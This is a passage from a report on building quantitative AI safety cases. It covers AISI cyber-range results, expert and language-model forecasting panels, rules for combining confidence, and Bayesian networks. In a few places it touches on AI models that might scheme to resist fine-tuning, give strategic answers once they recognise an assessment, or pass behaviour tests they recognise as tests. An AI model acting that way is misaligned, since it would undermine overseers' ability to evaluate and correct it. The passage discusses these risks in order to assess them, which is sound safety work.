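| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
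| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, a developer could have cited its model's failure on the Cooling Tower range as evidence that the model could not attack industrial systems. AISI warned against that conclusion because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial systems. Within about a month, a later version of the model completed the range.

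A record that counts only complete runs also doesn't show how close a model came to finishing. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed three runs. An assessor who saw only that Opus 4.6 had failed every run could have missed that the next model was likely to succeed.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as having stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Constantin reports that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, a price that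 would not deter even the "technical non-expert" in the UK template. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

These results are strong evidence against a claim that the models lack the skill, but they are not rates of success against real companies. Attacks on the two earlier ranges started inside the network, which had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. On Zero Energy, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error affected the test. A claim about harm in deployment depends on safeguards and defenders as well as skill.

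A developer can express its safety margin as the time until later models are likely to use it up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. If the danger threshold is four times the current task length, models would reach it after two doublings, which would take 16 months at the slower rate and just over nine at the faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so even nine months could be too long. The evidence for a model already in use can also become outdated, because users find better ways to elicit its skills.

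### Asking experts

Some claims in a safety case are about what people will do. Barrett and colleagues discuss the claim that a developer will take its system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. A successful drill shows that staff know the procedure, but not whether executives would follow it when a shutdown was expensive. Records of how companies have handled product recalls may help the assessor judge this, but otherwise the assessor needs expert judgement.

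The Delphi method is a common way to collect expert judgment. A facilitator asks each expert privately for a probability and the reasons for it, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or a set number of rounds has passed. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if all the experts started from the same report.

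Calibration questions, whose answers the facilitator knows, show how far to trust each expert. The facilitator might ask for 90% intervals on 20 quantities, such as the number of ransomware attacks in a given year. A well-calibrated expert's intervals should contain about 18 of the true values. Such an expert has only a 4% chance of capturing 15 or fewer, so anyone who scores that low is probably overconfident.

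This check is much weaker for the small probabilities that matter most in a safety case. Suppose an expert gives 100 events a probability of 1% each, but such events happen 3% of the time. There is a 19% chance that no more than one of them happens, which would make the expert look well calibrated.

The facilitator must also choose how to pool the answers. If three experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. With a limit of 2%, the system passes on the median and fails on the mean. The mean is right if one of the three is correct and nobody can tell which. The median limits the effect of a single careless answer, but it does the same to the answer of a single expert who has noticed something the others missed. Before choosing, the facilitator should ask the expert who said 10% to explain why.

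Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both a field such as biosecurity and the current state of AI. Workshop participants suggested skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted whether these forecasters could estimate how much a given AI skill helps with one step of an attack. They also observed that experts struggle to give informed answers without test results or past incidents to start from. Expert elicitation can therefore help interpret other evidence but can't replace it.

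### Panels of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model as the whole panel. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each copy one of 40 expert roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimated the probability of an event, received a summary of all the answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least between rounds received the most weight.

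The team tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had over six months' more information. The panel's members also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

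Calibration is only one part of accuracy. If 35 of 100 events happen, someone who gives every event a probability of 35% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters, which can improve calibration without making this distinction any better. The weighting is also questionable, because a copy that repeats the same wrong answer in every round gets more weight than one that corrects its answer.

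Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the UK cyber template would hold. For seven of them, the estimates ranged from 62% (limited knowledge of how attackers might enhance the model) to 73% (attackers having better data than the evaluators). The eighth, that a model might scheme to resist fine-tuning, was put at 19%. Ten repeats of each estimate had standard deviations of four to seven percentage points, so the method is fairly reproducible, but the seven high figures are too close together to rank with much confidence. All 50 copies share the same training, so repeating the process would not reveal an error common to them all.

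Language models have become much better forecasters since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026. In September the institute launched a public dashboard of risk forecasts from four leading models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research, and the dashboard shows the median of their answers.

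The median forecast was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The separate forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and human experts who answered a similar question gave 2%. Matching superforecasters on questions that resolve within months doesn't show which of these figures is best, because nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened. The spread is useful because it shows that an assessor who consulted only one model could get an answer five times higher or lower than with another.

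Using AI to judge the safety of AI is also circular. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that broke into Zero Energy, supplied one of the four forecasts. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give biased or strategic answers if they can tell what an assessment is for. They want human oversight and checks against real outcomes, but they don't conclude that assessors should avoid such forecasts. For a safety case, a sensible minimum is to use models from several developers and to test them on questions from the same field whose answers have recently become known.

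### From benchmark scores to risk

Jackson and colleagues write that a benchmark score is most useful as a sign that a capability exists. It provides little evidence of how likely or how harmful the use of that capability would be. SaferAI's cyber models fill this gap with estimators' judgments of how much an AI system that can solve a given benchmark task would help an attacker.

The result depends on the estimators' judgement more than on the precision of the score. Suppose AI raises the benchmark score from 50% to 60%. One expert might estimate that an attacker's chance of getting into a network rises from 10% to 11% as a result, and another that it rises from 10% to 20%. Measuring the score to within one point would not resolve their disagreement.

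The mapping also stops working when models reach the top of the scale. Without the token limit, models solve so many of AISI's hacking tasks that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can manage. Two models could both score 100% and pose very different risks. Workshop participants wanted benchmarks that match particular attack scenarios, which would leave the experts less to guess.

### What each kind of evidence can support

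The table sorts evidence by the strongest quantity that an assessor can defend.

| Quantity | Typical evidence | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A rate | Repeated runs on requests sampled from real use | Independent runs and a reliable judge of failure |
| A likelihood ratio | Capability tests, audits for hidden goals, detectors of deceptive answers | Miss and false-alarm rates from cases where the truth is known |
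| A range of judgement | Forecasts of executives' behaviour, mappings from benchmarks to risk, incomplete incident records | Several informed people, their reasons and some check on their calibration |
| No defensible number | Behaviour tests that the model may recognise, interpretability findings that nobody has validated, attack routes that nobody has listed | A reference case or comparable record, which does not yet exist |

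The same method can belong in different rows. One red-team exercise usually supports a range based on judgement. It supports a likelihood ratio if the developer has measured how often the team finds planted weaknesses, and a rate if many similar teams make separate attempts. A capability test belongs in the bottom row if nobody has tried it on a model that has the capability.

### Whether to force a number

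One argument for giving a number even in the bottom row is that the decision to deploy implies one. If the possible harm is 1,000 times as large as the benefit of deployment, deploying makes sense only if the probability of harm is below 0.1%. Executives who deploy without stating a probability have still acted as if it were that low. Describing a probability in words can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, in which people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently.

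Barrett and colleagues' example on the other side is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously concerned about how its rubber seals would behave in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. People in an organisation can pass on a number without its caveats. Barrett and colleagues also warn that developers who assess their own systems are prone to motivated reasoning. Such reasoning can easily distort a probability that no one can check.

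An assessor can often avoid inventing a number by treating favourable evidence and doubts differently. If favourable evidence has no defensible likelihood ratio, the assessor can assign it a ratio of 1, which leaves confidence unchanged. For example, if a model passes a behaviour test that it may have recognised as a test, the developer gets no credit for the pass. But leaving out a doubt in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is the least cautious figure possible.

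The assessor can work out how large a doubt could be before it changed the decision. Suppose the decision requires 95% confidence and all the other doubts add up to 3%. The chance that an unlisted attack route makes the claim false can then be at most 2%. The assessor can ask whether anyone can defend putting this chance at 2% or less, without having to estimate it. If nobody can, the developer has to narrow the claim, add a safeguard that also works against unlisted routes, or hold the system back.

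## Carrying confidence from the evidence up to the main claim

After assigning a confidence to each piece of evidence, an assessor combines these figures, one step of the argument at a time, into a confidence for the top claim. The result depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven rules to a claim that rests on three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, c is the confidence in a subclaim, d is the doubt (1 − c) and w is a weight.

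| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | None about dependence | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | The subclaims are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | Each later figure takes the earlier subclaims as true | 0.761 |
| Simple average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | The subclaims cover separate situations of equal weight | 0.85 |
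| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | The subclaims cover separate situations of known weight | 0.865 |
| Best single leg | The largest c | Any one subclaim is enough; none about dependence | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Any one subclaim is enough, and they fail independently | 0.997 |

The conditional chain uses 0.89 and 0.95 for its second and third factors, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

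The right rule for combining confidence in subclaims depends on how they support the claim above them. The claim may need all of them, each may cover a different situation, or each may be a separate argument for the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after checking that the subclaims logically imply the claim and that someone has looked for defeaters and dealt with them. An unresolved defeater leaves its target and every claim above it unsupported, however high the other confidence figures are.

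### When the claim needs every subclaim

Most steps in a safety case break a claim into parts that must all be true. Doubt in the claim is then the chance that at least one part is false, which depends on how much the doubts overlap.

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, illustrate overlap with two events that have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. Suppose these are the doubts in subclaims A and B:

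| Overlap between the doubts | Chance that both are false | Chance that at least one is false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: whenever B is false, so is A | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Independent | 0.064 | 0.446 | 0.554 |
| None: A and B are never both false | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Confidence in the claim can't fall outside the range from 0.49 to 0.71, whatever the relationship between A and B. For any number of necessary subclaims, the limits are:

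1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ confidence that all are true ≤ smallest confidence

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For Bloomfield and Rushby's three subclaims, the range is 0.55 to 0.8.

Adding up the doubts gives the lower limit on confidence without any assumption about dependence, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows how the subclaims relate. Doubts add up exactly when they are mutually exclusive, as in the last row of the table. Independent doubts overlap a little, so the total doubt is less than their sum. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that independent doubts add up exactly and that the rule relies on independence.

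The product rule requires independence. When the doubts are small, it gives nearly the same confidence as subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100%. For two subclaims at 99%, the product gives 98.01% and the sum gives 98%. The gap widens as the doubts grow.

Ferson and colleagues warn against assuming independence by default, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example where the assumption fails. In their example, a developer argues that two programs on one computer cannot interfere with each other, because neither can take the other's processing time or reach the other's memory. The same operating system enforces both limits, so one bug could break both. When doubts overlap like this, multiplying the confidence in each part understates confidence in the whole claim.

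In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum of doubts and the product. In their later comparison, however, the conditional chain gives 0.761, which is higher than the product (0.612), because the truth of each subclaim makes the next one more likely.

The conditional chain gives the exact probability that all the subclaims are true, whether or not they are independent. It suits activities that follow one another. The estimators must answer conditional questions, such as "If monitoring does detect the attack in time, how likely are staff to respond in time?"

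### Taking a system offline within seven days

Barrett and colleagues tried the sum of doubts and the product on their example of a developer that claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

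Each subclaim depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim, such as the claim that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. Another side-claim, that the three activities follow one another without delay, makes seven components in total.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence supports the subclaims about detection, revision and removal with confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The side-claims lower these to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. Their product is 0.22, which the side-claim about delays reduces to about 0.2. Adding the doubts instead gives a confidence of zero, because the doubts of 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44 total more than 1.

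The upper limit is more useful here. The chance that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 0.48, the figure for detection, no matter how the subclaims depend on one another. Monitoring is therefore the first thing to improve, and the developer can see this without choosing between the two rules.

In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby replied that the product is exact in this case. They read the figures as a conditional chain, because the deadline for revision runs from detection and the deadline for removal runs from the top claim becoming false.

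Whether they are right depends on which question the estimators answered. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and staff may support all three activities. Evidence that monitoring is fast would then also be evidence that the rest of the response is fast. Suppose an assessor would be 90% confident that revision meets its deadline if detection does, and 80% confident that removal meets its deadline if both detection and revision do. With 0.48 for detection, the chain would give 0.48 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.35, before allowing for delays between the activities.

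Even a correct chain gives only the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines. The seven-day claim could still be true if the developer missed one. For example, detection might take two days and revision three, leaving two days for the shutdown. The chain therefore gives a lower limit on the probability of the seven-day claim. An assessor who could estimate a distribution for the length of each activity could get a more accurate figure by simulating the total time and counting how often it exceeds seven days.

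### How doubt builds up in a long argument

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each of the seven components would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%. If all seven have the same confidence p, the two rules give:

Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any component, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

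Bloomfield and Rushby show the same effect in an argument with several levels. If a claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 0.99, their product is 0.96. Each of those four components may itself be the conclusion of a similar step, and so on down the tree. If only the items at the bottom are at 0.99, confidence in the top claim falls to 0.85 with two levels, about 0.5 with three, and less than 0.1 with four levels and 256 bottom items.

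With either rule, confidence in the top claim depends only on the figures at the bottom of the tree, not on how the steps in between are arranged. A thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one because each extra condition adds some doubt. Deleting a condition from the document raises the calculated confidence, but the system is no safer if the condition still matters.

Splitting a step can raise confidence if the smaller steps are easier to justify. At its higher levels, the aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to write detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in checking code directly against the general requirements. If the detailed requirements let the assessor be 97% confident in each of two smaller steps, the product is 94%.

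Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result of a step by a factor that reflects how well the developer has justified that step. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce, so they want assessors to at least give reasons for each one.

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give such low figures for the top claim. They still use them in special cases and to find weak points. But when a claim needs all its parts, a low figure may be correct, and switching to a rule that gives a higher one would hide the doubt without reducing it.

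### When the subclaims cover separate situations

A developer may divide a claim by hazard or operating condition and argue for each part separately. If exactly one of these situations will apply, the confidence in the claim is the weighted average of the confidences in each.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another hazard alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. The confidences for these situations are 90%, 95% and 80%:

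0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

The side-claim is that the list of situations is complete and none of them overlap. They assign this 99% confidence and arrive at 89.6%.

The average can mislead if the system will meet several of the situations. Suppose half of the requests to an AI assistant are about programming, 30% are about customer service and 20% are about scientific research. An assessor is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 confident, respectively, that the assistant is safe for these uses. The weighted average, 0.865, is the chance that a randomly chosen request belongs to a safe use.

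Over a year, the assistant will handle all three kinds of request. The claim that it is safe for every use requires all three subclaims to be true, so confidence in that claim lies between 0.55 and 0.8. A safety case for a whole deployment usually makes this broader claim, and averaging the confidence in the three subclaims would overstate the confidence in it.

### When separate arguments support the same claim

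An argument leg is one of several separate lines of argument for the same claim. If any one leg is enough to establish the claim, the claim loses its support only when every leg fails. If the legs are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of the probabilities that each one fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run in normal use. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

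The limits under any dependence are:

largest confidence ≤ confidence that at least one leg succeeds ≤ sum of the confidences

If two legs of an argument each have a confidence of 49%, multiplying their doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. The upper limit is the sum of the confidences, capped at 100%. The lower limit is the confidence in the strongest single leg, which is the safe choice when the legs may share a flaw, such as a weak elicitation method.

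The product of doubts can also count an assessor's initial confidence twice. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident in the claim before seeing either leg, and each leg alone would raise this to 95% or 90%. The initial odds are 4 to 1, and the two likelihood ratios are 4.75 and 2.25. If the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' rule gives:

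4 × 4.75 × 2.25 ≈ 43 to 1, or 97.7%

The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the doubts. The two methods nearly agree when the initial confidence is 50%, because Bayes' rule then leaves 0.6% doubt. An assessor who was already fairly confident should therefore combine likelihood ratios instead of multiplying doubts.

### When a side-claim fails

At every step, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in the subclaim by the confidence in the side-claim, as they do for evidence. If the step itself is less than certain, they multiply by a further factor. For example, a subclaim at 0.8, a side-claim at 0.9 and a factor of 0.95 for the step give a confidence of 0.684 in the claim above.

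Multiplying in this way assumes that the claim is certainly false whenever the side-claim is false. The full calculation has a second term:

P(claim) = P(side-claim) × P(claim | side-claim) + P(not side-claim) × P(claim | not side-claim)

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) includes both terms. For each assumption, an assessor judges how believable the claim is if the assumption holds and how believable it is if the assumption fails. Setting the second judgement to complete disbelief gives the same result as plain multiplication.

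Complete disbelief is a cautious choice when nobody can say what would happen if the side-claim failed, but it can produce an absurd result, as with the two legs about unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessor is 90% confident in the side-claim that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent. They multiply 99.5% by 0.9 to get 89.5%, and conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low.

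But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gives alone. By this calculation, a second favourable argument makes the assessor less confident than before. If the two legs turn out to depend on each other, the testing has not become worse, and the assessor can still rely on the better leg:

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%

This correction follows from combining Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for the best single leg with the formula for both outcomes of the side-claim, though they do not make the correction themselves.

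The correction works because this side-claim is only about whether the legs are independent. Suppose the side-claim were instead that the developer tested and analysed the same version of the program that it released. If that were false, neither leg would provide much evidence about the released version. If confidence in the main claim were then only 20%, overall confidence in it would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. The assessor therefore has to ask, for each side-claim, how much support the main claim would keep if the side-claim were false.

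### Separating disbelief from missing evidence

An assessor may be 50% confident in a claim because the evidence is evenly balanced or because there is no evidence at all. Herd and colleagues keep these cases apart with Subjective Logic, a form of probability that divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three parts add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, they are usually:

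belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With 49 observations for a claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. With no observations, uncertainty is 1. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the assessor adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. If that share is one half, both opinions become 50%, but a few more tests could substantially change only the second.

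The method has its own versions of the product and the product of doubts, and rules for merging several sources of evidence about one claim. Herd and colleagues applied it to a small argument in which every step had an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the main claim was only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

Several of the rules still assume that the evidence comes from independent sources. Herd and colleagues say the sources are often not independent in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the steps above it, because they mix the question of whether an argument is sound with that of how strong it is.

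### Residual doubts

Some defeaters remain after the developer has done all it can or chooses to do. For instance, a system may tolerate one failed sensor, but two could fail on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby let a developer accept such a residual doubt only after showing that its risk is small enough. A doubt with a significant risk counts as an ordinary defeater, and the developer has to eliminate or reduce it.

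Minor doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable when 100 would not. If each warning has a 0.1% chance of making the claim false, ten add at most 1 percentage point of doubt, and 100 add at most 10.

The assessor can leave out doubts that are negligible even when many are combined. For any other accepted doubt, the assessor can estimate the probability that it will have no effect, and carry this probability up the argument in the same way as the confidence in a subclaim.

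Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for novel cyberattacks. Suppose monitoring might take longer than a day to notice a new kind of attack. To decide whether that doubt is acceptable, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and damage of an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from whatever attack occurs. The developer could then argue about the effect of those measures without predicting the attack.

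### Choosing a rule at each step

An assessor can work up from the evidence, following this procedure at each step:

1. Check that the subclaims and side-claim together imply the claim, and that no defeater remains unresolved. If either check fails, repair the argument before calculating anything.
2. Decide whether the claim needs every subclaim, whether exactly one of several situations will apply, or whether each subclaim is a separate leg.
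3. If the claim needs every subclaim, use the conditional chain when the estimates are conditional. Use the product when there is a good argument for independence, and the sum of doubts otherwise.
4. If exactly one situation will apply, use the weighted average.
5. If the subclaims are separate legs, use the best one. Use the product of doubts only if there is good reason to think the legs independent and the assessor had no more than even confidence beforehand.
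6. Estimate the confidence that would remain if the side-claim failed, and include it. Use zero if nobody can defend a higher figure.
7. Add any residual doubts that are too large to ignore.
8. Work out the limits under any dependence. If the decision would be the same at both ends of the range, stop. Otherwise, look for evidence about the dependence or model it with a Bayesian network.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not raise novices to an apprentice's level of hacking skill. The claim depends on two subclaims: that the model lacks the skill, and that users cannot add it through further training.

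An assessor starts out 50% confident in the subclaim that the model lacks the skill. A set of hacking tasks alone would raise that to 95%, and a trial with human novices alone would raise it to 90%. The assessor is 90% confident that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and relies only on the stronger one if they are not, which gives a combined confidence of 99%. The assessor is also 96% confident in the second subclaim, that users cannot add the skill, and puts the residual doubts at 1%. Because nobody knows how the two subclaims relate, the assessor adds the doubts of 1%, 4% and 1%, which leaves 94% confidence in the main claim.

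If the assessor gives no credit for the second leg, the doubts are 5%, 4% and 1%, which leaves 90% confidence. A decision that requires 85% confidence can go ahead in either case. If the decision requires 93%, the developer first needs better evidence that the hacking tasks and the human trial would not both miss the same skill.

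## Using Bayesian networks when claims depend on one another

If the limits that hold under any dependence don't settle a decision, the assessor has to model how the claims depend on one another. A Bayesian network does this with a graph of uncertain quantities, in which arrows show direct dependence and each quantity has its own probability table. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method in a 1988 book. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Only one spoke well of quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities.

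### Nodes, arrows and tables

Bloomfield and Rushby build a small network for the claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. Each uncertain quantity is a node. The developers derive the system from the same specification as the test oracle, which decides whether each test output is right. Arrows therefore run from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from both of these to the test result. A fifth node, testability, describes how easily tests based on the specification would reveal its errors.

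The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node needs a probability for every combination of its parents' states:

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is correct | None | 99% |
| Testability is high | Specification | 95% if the specification is correct, 20% if not |
| System is correct | Specification | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
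| Oracle is correct, given a correct specification | Specification, testability | 99% if testability is high, 70% if low |
| Oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | Specification, testability | 2% if testability is high, 1% if low |
| Tests pass, given a correct system | System, oracle | 100% if the oracle is correct, 50% if not |
| Tests pass, given an incorrect system | System, oracle | 5% if the oracle is correct, 30% if not |

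Bloomfield and Rushby describe these figures as "plucked from the air", so only the method matters here.

The probability of any complete set of states is the product of one entry from each table. With Z for the specification, A for testability, S for the system, O for the oracle and T for the test result:

P(Z, A, S, O, T) = P(Z) × P(A | Z) × P(S | Z) × P(O | Z, A) × P(T | S, O)

A missing arrow is also an assumption. No arrow joins the system to the oracle, so once the assessor knows whether the specification is correct, learning about the system provides no further information about the oracle. The arrows must not form a loop, because the product would then not define a consistent set of probabilities.

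### How often an incorrect system passes

Averaging over testability simplifies the calculation. If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 97.55%. If the specification is incorrect, that probability is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 1.2%.

Now imagine a million systems. The specification is correct for 990,000 of them, and 1% of those systems are incorrect, which makes 9,900. Half of the other 10,000 are incorrect, which makes 5,000. The 14,900 incorrect systems divide as follows:

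| Specification | Oracle | Incorrect systems | Share that pass | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 9,657 | 5% | 483 |
| Correct | Bad | 243 | 30% | 73 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Incorrect | Bad | 4,940 | 30% | 1,482 |
| Total | | 14,900 | | 2,041 |

An incorrect system therefore passes 2,041 times in 14,900, or 13.7% of the time. Most of these passes come from the last group, in which the same faulty specification made both the system and the oracle wrong. Across all million systems, 3.4% of oracles are bad, compared with 35% among the incorrect systems. An assessor who treated the oracle as independent of the system would use the 3.4% figure and conclude that an incorrect system passes only 5.9% of the time.

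The assessor can use the same tables to reason from causes to effects, predicting that 97.3% of all systems will pass, or from effects to causes. A pass raises the probability that the system is correct from 98.51% to 99.79%, and learning that a system is incorrect raises the probability of a faulty specification from 1% to 34%. Software such as Hugin, which Bloomfield and Rushby used, recalculates every node whenever the user fixes the state of one.

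### An error in the printed results

Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33.07% chance that an incorrect system passes, but their tables give 13.7%. The tables reproduce all eight printed results exactly if one value is changed: the chance that a bad oracle passes an incorrect system must be 85.7% instead of 30%.

| Result | Printed | Recalculated from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% |
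| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% |
| System is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.79% |
| System is correct, given a fail | 59.21% | 52.96% |
| Incorrect system passes, if testability is high | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| Correct system passes, if testability is high | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| System is correct, given a pass and high testability | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| System is correct, given a fail and high testability | 36.33% | 34.86% |

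The likely cause is a data entry error. The figure 85.7% is 30/35, the result if someone enters 30 for "pass" and 5 for "fail" and the tool rescales the two to add up to 100%. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues warned in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1997) that Hugin can rescale entries this way, which may hide a mistake. The printed figures come from the December 2025 version, and Bloomfield and Rushby released a revision in March 2026.

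Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a simpler version without the testability node, in which the oracle is correct 95% of the time if the specification is correct and 2% of the time if it is not. In this version, an incorrect system passes 14.05% of the time, so leaving out that node does not explain the printed figure.

The correction weakens their conclusion that testing has "rather poor evidential weight" in this model. The printed figure gives a likelihood ratio of 98.53/33.07, or about 3, for a pass, but the correct ratio is about 7. Their advice to check testability before running the tests still holds, since high testability raises the ratio to 13. A failed test is also still weak evidence of a fault, because a system that fails is slightly more likely to be correct than faulty.

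### The same structure for an AI evaluation

An AI capability test has a similar structure, with the model's true capability in place of the system's correctness and the grader in place of the oracle. The result also depends on how well the test elicits that capability. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Node | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | None | 20% |
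| Elicitation is good | None | 80% |
| Grader is reliable | Elicitation | 95% if elicitation is good, 50% if weak |
| Test finds nothing, capability absent | All three | 98% |
| Test finds nothing, capability present, good elicitation | All three | 5% with a reliable grader, 40% with an unreliable one |
| Test finds nothing, capability present, weak elicitation | All three | 60% with a reliable grader, 75% with an unreliable one |

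The network has an arrow from elicitation to the grader because the same team usually handles elicitation and builds the grader. A team that misunderstands what the skill would look like will probably write weak prompts and a weak grader.

If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 20% to 4.6%. An outside auditor then examines the grader. If the auditor finds it reliable, the probability falls to 2.8%. If the auditor finds it unreliable, the probability rises to 14%, which reverses most of the reduction from the clean test result. Without the arrow between elicitation and grader, this probability would be 11%. It is higher with the arrow because finding the grader unreliable also raises the probability that the elicitation was weak, from 22% before the audit to 73%.

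Evidence from real use can also change the probabilities of claims earlier in the network. If there was no audit and a user later shows that the model has the capability after all, the probability that elicitation was weak rises from 22% to 71%. The developer then has reason to doubt every other clean result from the same team, including results for capabilities that no user has yet demonstrated.

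### How much the starting figures matter

Every node without parents needs a prior, and the result depends on these priors. In the software example, the prior for the specification affects both the starting point and the strength of the evidence. If the assessor is 90% confident in the specification instead of 99%, an incorrect system passes 26% of the time instead of 13.7%, because more of the incorrect systems are tested with a bad oracle. The chance that a system that passed is incorrect then rises from 0.2% to 1.7%. A likelihood ratio taken from such a network is therefore valid only for the priors used in that network.

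### The nuclear software network

Fenton and colleagues built a much larger network with an independent assessor who advises a safety authority on whether to license software for nuclear plants. The software belonged to the most critical class, which includes reactor shutdown systems. The network covered only the first stage of development, from the requirements to the computer system specification. Its final node represented the safety adequacy of that specification, on five levels from "awful" to "wonderful".

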